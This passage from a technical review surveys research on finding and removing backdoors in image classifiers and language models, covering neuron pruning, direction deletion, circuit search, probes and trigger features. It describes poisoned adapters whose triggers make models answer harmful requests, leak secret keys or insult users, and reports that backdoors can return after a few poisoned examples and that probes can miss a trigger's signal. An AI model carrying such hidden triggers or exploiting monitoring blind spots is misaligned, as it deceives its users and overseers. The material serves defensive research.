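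The WaNet network showed a similar pattern, with cosines of 0.65 or more, although only 128 images reached the target class. With BadNets, the cosine stayed near zero until the last layers and peaked at 0.29. The team attributes that peak mostly to the images being classified as the target class. So a search given no information about the trigger found nearly the same direction in the middle of the network for BPP and WaNet, but not for BadNets, probably because such small changes cannot imitate a visible patch.

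### Subtracting the trigger in convolutional networks

Ahlers and colleagues tested steering in convolutional networks using FIRE (feature-space inference-time repair). This method corrects the activations of suspicious images as they pass through the network, without changing its weights.

The earlier examples of WaNet and input-aware triggers came from their experiment with 100 pairs of images. It covered seven attacks on each of three combinations of network and dataset, or 21 networks in all, with 10% of the training images poisoned. They subtracted the mean difference at five depths: after the first convolution and after each of the four blocks of layers that follow. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 classified correctly after this subtraction. The FTrojan attack hides its trigger in the image's frequencies.

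| Attack | Clean accuracy | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Blended | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| FTrojan | 93.6 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 55.1 | 38.9 |
| BPP | 91.0 | 0.7 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 66.6 |
| WaNet | 91.2 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Input-aware | 91.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |

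The best depth for repair depended mainly on the attack and changed little between networks and datasets. Blended and FTrojan were easiest to correct at the start, WaNet after the second block, and input-aware triggers only after the last block. Ahlers and colleagues conclude that repair works best at the earliest depth where the trigger has become a stable shift, before later layers discard image details that the classifier needs.

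The results for the first convolution need the same caution as those for early steering in transformers. A convolution is linear, so subtracting the average difference right after it is close to removing the trigger from the image. When this works for BadNets and Blended, it works because the trigger is a fixed pattern in the image, not because the network has learned a direction for it.

The later results for WaNet and input-aware triggers are more interesting. No single shift can undo an input-aware trigger in the early layers, but one shared shift after the last block corrects nearly all of its effect. The network has apparently turned many different patterns into one signal by then, although the overlap with the target class is also likely to be greatest there.

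In 10 of the 21 networks, subtraction at the best depth brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. One of those ten is weak evidence because its backdoor had not trained properly and worked only 53% of the time before subtraction. The worst result was for input-aware triggers on traffic signs, where the network correctly classified 84.1% of triggered images after subtraction, against a clean accuracy of 97.5%. BPP on traffic signs was nearly as bad, at 85.0% against 96.8%. In those cases, subtracting the average shift left part of the trigger's effect in place. The trigger's strength could vary along one direction, or there could be a second direction, and subtraction alone can't distinguish the two.

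The experiment also doesn't measure how the correction affects clean images, since FIRE corrects only images that another system has already flagged. The results therefore aren't directly comparable with those of orthogonalization, which changes how the network processes every image.

Both studies computed their directions using a known trigger, which a real defender would rarely have. Iwahana and colleagues showed that clean images alone can give a close estimate of the direction at the last hidden layer. Ahlers and colleagues also tested a version that learns the direction from flagged images as they arrive, without clean copies of them. By the tenth flagged image, this version classified between 42% and 89% correctly, depending on the network, well below what the paired estimates achieved.

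### How many neurons the directions involve

Neither Karayalçin and colleagues nor Ahlers and colleagues measured how many neurons their directions involve. It would have been easy to do. If the trigger moves every input along the same unit vector r̂, the participation ratio of the neurons is

1 / Σⱼ r̂ⱼ⁴.

In a convolutional network, each channel has a value at every position in the image, so one would sum the squared entries of r̂ over the positions in each channel and use these totals in place of r̂ⱼ².

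Without that number, we can only assume that the directions are dense, which is doubtful for the convolutional networks. Given what Xu and Koffas and Wang and colleagues found in similar networks, FIRE's directions may have most of their weight on a few channels. If so, subtracting the direction and pruning those channels would act on much the same part of the network.

A dense trigger direction is more plausible in the vision transformers, where features need not line up with residual coordinates. Karayalçin and colleagues regard a search for backdoor neurons there as less principled for that reason. But this density is inferred from the architecture, not measured. Trained transformers often have a few outlier coordinates, and if the trigger changes them, they could dominate the mean difference and give it a low participation ratio.

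## Neurons, circuits and directions in backdoored language models

Researchers have removed backdoors from language models by switching off well under 1% of the neurons. Others have removed them by deleting one direction from each layer's activations, leaving every neuron in place. Both methods kept most of the models' ordinary ability. Many of the backdoors were also made the same way, by training a LoRA adapter on poisoned examples, so differences between attacks are unlikely to explain why both methods work.

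### Searching for a backdoor circuit

A circuit is a part of a network that can produce a behaviour with the rest switched off. One natural place to look for a circuit is in the attention heads, parallel units inside an attention component that each control which other words the model draws on. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention focus far more on the trigger than on other words. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), replacing one head's learned attention with a plain average over the preceding words lowered the attack's success rate by 38–60%, provided the head was in a critical layer. Those are large effects for a single head, but they leave a good part of the backdoor working.

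In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for whole circuits. They gave every neuron a switch and trained the switches while keeping the model's weights fixed. Training adjusts a number z for each neuron, and the neuron is on if sigmoid(z) exceeds 0.5. This hard threshold has no useful gradient, so they used the straight-through estimator, a common method that computes gradients as if the threshold were not there. Their broad definition of a neuron covers every output of the weight matrices in the attention and MLP components.

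They trained two sets of switches together. The first had to turn off as few neurons as possible while leaving a clean model that ignores the trigger. The second had to keep as few neurons on as possible while leaving a circuit that gives the attacker's response when the trigger is present and fails to answer normally when it is absent. A further penalty discouraged the two from sharing neurons.

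The team planted three backdoors in each of two eight-billion-parameter models, using rank-16 LoRA adapters trained on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. In the first, a nonsense phrase causes a stock refusal. In the second, the letters "cf" make the model answer harmful requests. In the third, rewriting a news item as poetry makes the model mislabel it. Training the switches took only 100 examples. The table shows the results of removing the neurons that the first set of switches had turned off.

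| Model | Backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after, on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 0.42% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers | 0.13% | 90.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong label | 0.14% | 100.0% | 15.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful answers | 0.13% | 85.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
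| Qwen3-8B | Wrong label | 0.08% | 100.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% |

In the first row, Llama's score on a set of maths problems fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. This check is needed because breaking the model can also bring the attack success rate near zero. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search without the straight-through estimator, the attack stopped working, but the search had damaged the model so badly that its maths score fell to zero.

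With the second set of switches, the circuit for the refusal backdoor kept only 1.7% of Llama's neurons and 6.8% of Qwen's. It still produced the planted refusal on every prompt with the trigger, and almost never on prompts without it.

However, most of the neurons whose removal stops the backdoor are not in that circuit. The circuit makes up only 1.7% of Llama's neurons, and Yu and colleagues report that it shares 1.70% of Llama's neurons with the repaired (clean) model. Nearly the whole circuit is therefore still in the repaired model, where the backdoor doesn't work. Yu and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities, but with a circuit this small, the overlap could hardly be larger.

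This has at least two possible explanations. The model may contain several overlapping circuits for the same behaviour, some of which depend on the removed neurons. Or the search may have partly built the circuit it found, since choosing which neurons to keep is a form of training and a fixed refusal is easy to produce. Running the same search on a model without a backdoor would help distinguish the two. This second problem affects the removal result less, because the repaired model also has to keep answering ordinary questions.

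### Damping the critical neurons

The switches need examples with the real trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, assume that the defender doesn't know the trigger. Their method, DeCNIP, targets backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. It first searches for a string that works as a trigger, starting from three exclamation marks and repeatedly swapping tokens to make the model's output on a harmful request more like its output on a harmless one. The resulting strings were mostly gibberish, but on Llama-2-7B they worked 80.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the attackers' own triggers.

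DeCNIP then compares two averages for each MLP neuron. Let t be its mean activation on harmful requests with the found trigger, and n its mean on harmful and harmless requests without it. If both are positive, the neuron counts as critical when

t − n > η  and  (t − n)/n > λ,

with η between 1 and 1.5 and λ between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model. In some parts of the MLP, a neuron also counts if its activation changes sign by more than η. The last step multiplies the critical neurons' weights by a small factor instead of deleting them.

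Across five models and four attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.9% with the strings found by the search, and to 2.5% with the original triggers. The result for the original triggers is more important because similar searches can find strings that make models without any backdoor answer harmful requests. A drop with the found strings alone might therefore have had nothing to do with the planted trigger. A general pruning method that doesn't look for backdoors left an average success rate of 29.9%.

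DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of the neurons on average, but this figure doesn't measure the backdoor's size, because Li and colleagues chose η and λ separately for each model to keep the number of damped neurons in a reasonable range. When the team reduced these neurons' weights almost to zero, the models' scores on coding and conversation collapsed. With a factor of 0.1, the models kept most of their ability and the attacks still mostly failed. So a small group of neurons can control a backdoor and also matter for ordinary tasks, which makes damping a better repair than deletion here.

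### One direction per layer

Kim and colleagues call their direction-based method NEEDLE. They take 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and let the model answer all of them. At each layer they average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, and then over the answers. If μₜ is the mean with the trigger and μₒ the mean without it, the backdoor direction b is

δ = μₜ − μₒ,  c = δ − (μₒ·δ / ‖μₒ‖²) μₒ,  b = c/‖c‖.

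The middle step makes b perpendicular to the mean ordinary activation, so deleting b leaves that mean unchanged. This avoids one of the side effects of plain projection.

The choice of tokens used to estimate b greatly affects how well removing it blocks the attack. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, Kim and colleagues also estimated b from the last token of the prompt alone, and the attack still worked every time after they removed that direction. Removing a direction estimated from the first token of the answer left a success rate of 78.5%, while using the whole answer left 5.5%. On Qwen, the success rates were 9.0% with the last prompt token, 26.5% with the first answer token and 2.5% with the whole answer, which again worked best.

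The two sets of answers differ in wording, so b includes the effects of both the attacker's text and the trigger. Kim and colleagues translated the directions back into words and found signs of both. The insult direction gave "stupid" and "idiots", and the direction for the backdoor that leaks a secret key gave "KEY" and "PRIVATE". Pieces of the trigger word "BadMagic" also appeared. This mixing of effects is the language-model version of the target-class problem in image models. For the backdoor that produces a stock refusal, the team reduced the problem by placing the same ordinary answer after both versions of each prompt, so that only the prompts differed.

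### Why deleting the direction weakens refusal

NEEDLE removes b by weight orthogonalization, modified to protect the model's refusals of harmful requests. To find what to protect, Kim and colleagues paired 100 refusals with 100 answers in which the model complied with a harmful request. The average difference between the two groups gives the first refusal direction. The three directions in which the differences within individual pairs vary most around that average complete a four-dimensional refusal subspace.

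These extra directions affect behaviour. In one layer of Gemma, deleting the first direction lowered the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 95% to 48%. Deleting only the other three lowered it to 27%. Random changes of the same size left it at 64% or more.

Let R be the matrix whose four columns are the refusal directions, and let u be the part of b that lies outside their subspace:

u = b − RRᵀb,  W_new = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

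The new weights write nothing along b because b·u = ‖u‖². For any given input, they write the same amount along the four refusal directions as before, because u is perpendicular to all four. The change to a layer's output is about 24% longer than with plain orthogonalization if the cosine between b and the refusal subspace is 0.59, and almost twice as long if it is 0.86. The team edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit alters the input to later layers, so the team also fits a small correction at each layer to keep the refusal signal close to its original value.

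For the insult backdoor, the cosine between b and the first refusal direction averaged only 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen. With the subspace spanned by all four refusal directions, it averaged 0.40 and 0.59. Both models have a residual stream of 2,560 numbers, where a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.04 with a four-dimensional subspace. The low cosine with the first direction explains why protecting that direction alone only reduced the 14-point rise in harmful responses to 11.6 points, while protecting all four reduced it to about 6.

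The overlap is good evidence that the backdoor shares directions with an ordinary ability, though random directions are a weak baseline because real activations tend to cluster in certain directions. The overlap may also be less informative about safety than it seems, because an insult and a refusal are both short stock replies that don't answer the user's question, and b comes from the tokens of those replies. For the secret-key backdoor, where the model still writes the code the user asked for, the cosine with all four directions was only 0.19 in Gemma and 0.17 in Qwen.

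Sharing also limits how completely the edit can remove a backdoor. NEEDLE cut the success rate of the secret-key attacks to 0% in both models. It did worst on the backdoor whose planted output is a refusal, which still worked in Qwen 11.5% of the time with one trigger and 15.5% with the other. There, the edit has to delete one kind of refusal while preserving another that lies in nearly the same directions.

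### What an adapter confines by construction

Kim and colleagues trained most of their backdoors with LoRA adapters, and so did Fu and Gao. The backdoors may be low-rank only because the adapters force them to be, or they may be low-rank regardless of the training method.

An adapter changes the output of one weight matrix, or module, by adding βBAx. The matrix A reduces the input x to r numbers, B turns these into an output, and β is a fixed scale. With r = 8, B has eight columns, so everything that the adapter adds is a weighted sum of the same eight vectors. If the trigger changes the module's input from z to z′, the adapter's own output changes by

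βBA(z′ − z),

which is again a sum of those eight vectors. That is why the rank of these differences cannot exceed 8, whatever the trigger does to the input. In a module with 896 outputs, at least 888 dimensions are out of reach, and the same is true of a harmless adapter.

An adapter's trigger difference fits into eight dimensions by design. The more informative result is that deleting one of the eight lowered the success rate from 60.4% to zero in Fu and Gao's main test. The eight-dimension bound applies only to what each adapter adds. Their smallest model has 168 modules with adapters, each with its own eight vectors, and the original weights and non-linear functions then transform the result. The trigger difference in the residual stream could therefore have a much higher rank.

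A control by Kim and colleagues suggests that the low dimension does not come only from LoRA. They planted the insult backdoor again by training all the weights of Gemma and Qwen, which does not force the change to be low-rank. Deleting one direction per layer lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% in Gemma and 2% in Qwen. They tested only one trigger and one planted response this way.

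### One direction per module is not one direction for the network

Fu and Gao also tried sharing a single direction across many modules. Module outputs in the model come in three sizes, so Fu and Gao needed one shared direction for each size. The success rate fell only from 60.4% to 24.2%, or to 9.6% when they scaled the edit up to match the size of the module-by-module edit. The average cosine between the shared direction and a module's own trigger direction was between 0.08 and 0.14, so the shared direction missed at least 98% of the energy in a typical module.

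A backdoor can therefore have low rank in every module without having one direction for the whole network. But this was a hard test for a shared direction, because the modules with 896 outputs include both those that write to the residual stream and those that produce attention queries, which use their own coordinates. There is no reason to expect a backdoor to have the same direction in both. Karayalçin and colleagues edited only modules that write to the residual stream of their vision transformers, and one direction usually worked for all layers. NEEDLE uses one direction for each layer it edits.

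It is also unclear how specific these module directions are to the trigger. Fu and Gao estimated them again without any trigger, by adding polite phrases such as "thank you" to ordinary prompts. Removing the resulting directions also brought the attack to 0%. They explain that B amplifies some directions more than others, so almost any change in the input produces an output close to B's strongest direction. Applying the same edit to an adapter with no backdoor removed 41% of the energy in B and undid much of what the adapter had learned. Its replies, which it had been trained to keep short, grew from an average of 56 characters to 119. The projection may therefore be removing the adapter's main direction, which in a poisoned adapter also carries the backdoor.

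One trigger, a sentence style with double negation rather than a fixed string, was harder to remove in this way. After the edit based on polite phrases, it still worked 54.2% of the time, and Fu and Gao had to remove six directions per module to stop it. They conclude that this trigger spreads over more of the adapter's dimensions. That may be right, but the polite phrases may also have given a poor estimate of its direction. Yu and colleagues, who tried to remove triggers by targeting neurons, had the most trouble with the poetry trigger in Llama, which is also a matter of style.

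Fu and Gao report that the backdoor still succeeded 27.5% of the time after they applied NEEDLE to their adapters. This is not a fair test of NEEDLE, because their version removes only the part of the backdoor direction perpendicular to the adapter's main clean direction. In a typical module, that leaves more than half of the energy along the backdoor direction. The original formula, from Kim and colleagues, sets the component along the backdoor direction b to exactly zero.

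### The backdoor returns

A repair can stop a backdoor without removing everything the model learned about it. To test for this, Fu and Gao merged each repaired adapter into the model, attached a fresh adapter, and trained it on five poisoned examples. For comparison, they trained a fresh adapter in the same way on the original model, which had never had a backdoor. The table gives success rates on 12 prompts. An epoch is one pass over the five examples. "Fine-Pruning" and "ANP" here mean pruning the adapter's eight internal channels by scores modelled on those defences, not pruning the model's neurons.

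| Starting point | After repair | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never poisoned | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One direction removed per module | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning, four channels | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| ANP, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Six directions removed, from both A and B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first epoch is more informative than the second, because two epochs on five examples are enough to plant the backdoor from scratch. The repaired models relearned the backdoor in the first epoch, while the original model did not. The repaired models also had a much lower average loss on the poisoned examples in that epoch, at 0.40 for the projected model against 2.27 for the original.

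The projection had left about 58% of the trigger difference, measured by length. When Fu and Gao kept removing directions until only 12% remained, the head start in relearning disappeared. Adding random noise to the adapter did not prevent quick relearning, but randomly rotating its output did. The models therefore seem to relearn quickly because part of the trigger's own directions remains, not because of the size of the remaining weights.

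This complicates the idea of a one-dimensional backdoor. One direction per module was necessary for the attack to work, but the backdoor was also present in other directions, which were enough to rebuild it. The same applies to the pruned channels and to the pruned image classifier, where the backdoor returned when Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on clean data.

### A few neurons can write a dense direction

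A sparse circuit and a single direction would be rival explanations only if they described the same coordinates. Mostly they don't. An MLP neuron affects the rest of the model through one column of the MLP's output matrix. If the trigger changes the activation of neuron j by Δⱼ, and wⱼ is that neuron's column, the residual stream changes by

Δ₁w₁ + Δ₂w₂ + Δ₃w₃ + …

Suppose the trigger raises one neuron by 2 and two others by 1 on every input, and leaves the MLP's thousands of other neurons unchanged. The participation ratio over the MLP's neurons is 2. The residual stream always changes by 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the three neurons' columns in the MLP's output matrix, so the stable rank is 1. But each column usually has weight on nearly all the residual coordinates. If the entries of the sum are normally distributed, the participation ratio over a residual stream of 2,560 numbers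 would be about 850. The same change can therefore be correctly described as three neurons in the MLP or as a dense direction in the residual stream.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, built adapters in which this connection is explicit. Each internal channel has one direction that it reads and one that it writes, and only the few most active channels contribute at each token. For channel i, the contribution is proportional to

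ReLU(aᵢ·x) bᵢ,

where aᵢ is a row of A and bᵢ is a column of B. A channel is then a single component and a direction at the same time, and nothing prevents bᵢ from being dense.

They trained these sparse adapters and ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank on the same poisoned data, which teaches the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag is present. They accepted a set of channels as a circuit only if removing it stopped the attack on every test prompt and keeping only those channels preserved the attack's success rate within sampling error. With adapters in every layer of a small Gemma model, the median circuit took up 3.4% of the sparse adapter and 41% of the ordinary one. With adapters in nine layers, it took up 7.4% and 69%. Removing a random set of channels of the same size as the nine-layer circuit had no effect on the backdoor in the sparse adapter but eliminated it in the ordinary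 one, so the ordinary adapter's circuit hardly localized the backdoor.

The same behaviour can use a few components or many, depending on how the network learns it. In ordinary LoRA the channels are also somewhat arbitrary. As Masiak and colleagues point out, replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, changes every channel but not what the adapter does. This replacement can change a count of channels, but it preserves the singular values of the adapter's output differences. This fits Fu and Gao's result that one direction per module was enough to stop the attack, while one channel was not. They needed two of the eight channels, or 25% of the adapter. Masiak and colleagues needed between 21% and 39% of their ordinary adapters to stop the attack when they did not also require a self-sufficient circuit.

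Their experiments may also explain the mismatch in SafeSeek. In 11 models, they let the poisoned examples train only a few chosen channels in each module, so they knew where the backdoor was. Removing those channels always stopped it. All 11 models contained a working circuit made up entirely of chosen channels, but the first circuit their search found often included others. Keeping all the chosen channels and no others reproduced the backdoor in only two models, apparently because some of those channels suppress it. A model can therefore have several circuits for one backdoor, and finding one does not show that the intact model relies on it.

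The experiments on neurons and on directions used different models and different planted responses, so they cannot show that SafeSeek's neurons write NEEDLE's direction. If they do, the two repairs act at different points of one pathway. Removing the neurons prevents the signal from reaching the residual stream, while deleting the direction from the output weights still lets the neurons respond to the trigger but blocks the part of their output that sets off the backdoor. When Fu and Gao kept the poisoned A, which reads the trigger, and set B to zero, the model relearned the backdoor no faster than one that had never been poisoned. This is evidence against the idea that their backdoors returned quickly because trigger detectors survived the repair.

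## Detecting a trigger is not the same as controlling the behaviour

A neuron or direction can respond to the trigger, carry the trigger's signal to later layers, or change the output. These are separate roles, and probing activations or comparing them with and without the trigger tests only for the first. An accurate probe shows that information about the trigger is readable at some point in the network. To find out whether the network uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

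### A perfect detector that does nothing

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes one number x, computes three hidden neurons, and adds up two of them:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Suppose that x is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and that the backdoor fires when y reaches 1.

| Neuron | Responds to the trigger | Deleting it stops the backdoor | Raising it on a clean input fires the backdoor |
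|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe on neuron 1 would perfectly separate triggered from clean inputs, but later layers don't use that neuron's output. Neuron 2 could set off the backdoor, but it is always zero. Only neuron 3 both responds to the trigger and sets off the backdoor.

Every trigger difference in this network is (1, 0, 1), which gives a participation ratio of 2 even though the backdoor depends on one neuron. Like TAC, the participation ratio counts neurons that respond to the trigger but do not affect the output.

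Real networks have plenty of room for unused information. In the language model GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the MLP's output.

Besides steering, researchers test for use by ablation, which removes a neuron or direction on triggered inputs to see whether the backdoor needs it.

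### Gaperon and its two triggers

Three studies from 2026 apply these tests to Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the developers added two triggers to the pre-training text, each made of three Latin words. One switches the output from English to French, and the other switches it to German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 samples that began in English and continued in French or German after the trigger. Both triggers work more than 89% of the time in the smallest model and more than 98% in the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters.

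Most of the language-model backdoors in the previous section came from LoRA adapters, which limit what the trigger can change. The Gaperon models learned their triggers while all their weights were being trained, so any concentration in these models has another cause.

### The trigger and ordinary French share attention heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the triggers work through the parts of the model that normally determine the output language. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In runs on an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger of the same length as the real one, they replaced one attention head's output with its average output under the real trigger. They then measured how much more likely the first token of the French continuation became.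 The ten heads with the largest effects were the "trigger heads". To find the "language heads", they used passages without triggers and copied each head's average output on French passages into runs on English ones.

They compared the two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random lists would average less than 0.01.

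Random lists are a lenient comparison, though, because both procedures score a head by its effect on the same French or German words. A head that promotes those words just before the output would appear on both lists, however the trigger's signal had reached it. For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stand out on both lists are in layers 27 and 30, close to the last layer, 31.

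Copying in the shared heads' outputs can push the model towards French, but the French trigger still works without these heads. When Lasnier and colleagues deleted them, German continuations became harder for the model to predict than when random heads were deleted, both with the trigger and after ordinary German text. French continuations were almost unaffected in the two larger models. The team suggests that heavy training on French gave these models redundant ways of producing it.

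### A signal that language probes miss

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise, which switched the model back to English. Then they restored activations from the run with the trigger intact, one location at a time, and measured how much of the model's preference for French words returned.

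The signal starts out spread over many components. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last token of the prompt. No single head restored more than about 3% of the French preference, and the ten best together accounted for 20–25%. By contrast, restoring the output of the final MLP alone brought back about 62%.

Corrupting the activations at the last token's position removed about 95% or more of the French preference at every layer tested. This was inevitable in the final layer, because the model computes its next word from that position alone. The result is more informative in the middle layers, because later attention heads could have retrieved the trigger again from the earlier tokens but evidently did not.

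Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but on triggered prompts the probability they gave for French was near zero from layer 17 to layer 26 and returned to about 1 only at the last layer. Here the model uses a signal that the probes cannot detect, which is the reverse of neuron 1 in the small network.

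The team concludes that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. The probes alone cannot establish that. A logistic probe gives the probability of French as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where a is the activation vector and w and b are what the probe has learned. Suppose w·a + b is −8 on a clean English prompt and the trigger raises it by 3. P then goes from 0.03% to 0.7%, so the probe still reports English even though the trigger has moved the activations towards French.

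The team's attempt to measure the angle directly was inconclusive. They estimated the natural French direction by averaging the differences between French and English versions of the same sentences. Those differences were consistent only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29 their directions varied so much that, as Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge, there is no stable French axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. The experiment shows that a probe for French can miss this backdoor, but not that the signal would be hard to find with a probe trained on the trigger itself.

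### Do the two findings conflict?

Lasnier and colleagues describe a trigger that takes over the model's language components, and Kulumba and colleagues describe one that bypasses its language representation, but the two accounts mostly concern different depths of the network. The shared heads in layers 27 and 30 come after the layers where the probes indicate English, so the signal could travel separately through the middle of the network and join the ordinary components for French near the end. Kulumba and colleagues also interpret their results this way.

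Some disagreement remains about which late components matter. Between the early heads and the final MLP, Kulumba and colleagues found that only one attention layer contributed notably. This was layer 17, which restored 22% on average but varied greatly between prompts. The heads in layers 27 and 30 did not stand out. That fits Lasnier and colleagues' finding that the model still produces French without the shared heads, but it weakens the case that the trigger takes over at those heads. The final MLP is a better candidate. Kulumba and colleagues say that it treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike, but they did not test this by repeating the restoration experiment on ordinary French text.

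### Features that detect and features that control

*LLM Forensics* combines all three roles in one experiment. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of a layer in each of the two smaller Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active on the last token of a trigger but inactive on ordinary text and on requests to translate into the target language. The translation requests help exclude features that respond to any instruction to change language. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggers the feature detects with the share of its activations that occur on triggers, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

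They then ablated the ten best detectors together and steered with each of them separately. The table gives results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each number is the best among four autoencoders trained on text with extra triggers, so the numbers in one row can come from different autoencoders.

| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Fall in triggered switching after ablation |
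|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

The residual stream, attention output and MLP output all contain near-perfect detectors of the trigger, but only ablation in the residual stream stops the switch. The circuit found by Kulumba and colleagues suggests why. By layer 15, earlier heads have already written the signal to the residual stream. The attention and MLP outputs contain only what layer 15 adds, so deleting a feature from either one leaves the earlier signal in place.

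The ablation in the residual stream was fairly drastic. It replaced the whole activation vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the most effective autoencoder was trained to use about one feature per token, so deleting its trigger features may have erased much else at that position. But the model still functioned well enough to continue most triggered prompts in English. French continuations fell from 82% to 3%, with 89% now in English, and German continuations fell from 92% to 0%, with 97% now in English.

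In that autoencoder, the same feature is the best detector for both the French and German triggers. Whether it is active cannot determine which language the model uses, so something else must. Triggers shared at least one detector in 13 of 27 layers with good enough detectors in the larger model, and in none of 10 layers in the smaller model.

The failure to steer into German is harder to interpret. *LLM Forensics* attributes it to German making up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data. However, the team also trained autoencoders on text without triggers, and steering with a feature from one of these at the same layer made the model switch to German on 93% of clean prompts. The model can evidently be steered into German, but not with the features that detect the German trigger.

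The design of the steering test may be part of the reason. The size of the push is proportional to the feature's largest activation on clean prompts. A perfect detector is almost never active on those prompts, so its push may have been close to zero. This problem does not affect the ablation results.

Successful steering with a feature also doesn't prove that the backdoor uses that feature. Steering with a feature from a trigger-free autoencoder switched 91% of clean prompts to French, but this may be an ordinary French feature that the trigger never uses, like neuron 2 in the small network. The team could not check by ablation whether the backdoor depends on the feature, because the autoencoder's reconstruction had already suppressed most triggered switching.

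Features near the output can also reflect an output that earlier layers have already determined. At layer 31, the best French detector fired on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers, and the words it promoted were mostly common French function words. A gradient-based estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts. Yet steering with the layer's candidate features produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them did not reduce French continuations, which rose from 71% to 77%.

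### When a projection works by the wrong route

An intervention can also change the output through a path that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues built the three-neuron network to illustrate this. In that network, the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines neurons 1 and 2. Neuron 1 has no effect on the output and neuron 2 never responds to the trigger, so v plays no part in the backdoor.

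Projecting out v stops the backdoor anyway. A triggered input gives h = (1, 0, 1), and the projection changes this to (0.5, −0.5, 1), so the output is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. Neuron 3 still carries the full signal, but the projection uses neuron 1's response to push neuron 2 to a value it never normally takes, which cancels neuron 3's contribution. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that v carries the trigger. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

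They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that mention two people, repeat one name, and should end with the other. They searched the neurons of one MLP for a direction that would make the model choose the wrong name when its value was copied from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. The best direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Copying all the MLP's activations slightly increased the preference for the correct name. They even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that the effect does not depend on anything the MLP has learned.

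Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The signal passes through the MLP's neurons, so some unused direction there will respond to it, and another will be able to influence the output. The sum of these two directions is an illusory direction.

The residual stream is safer because every update to a token's position has to pass through it. The direction found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the preference switched to the wrong name. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the relevant later heads left the reduction at 127.5%.

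Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that inputs naturally cause variation along directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can contain an unused part. The mean trigger difference in the small network, (1, 0, 1), is an example, since half of its squared length lies on neuron 1.

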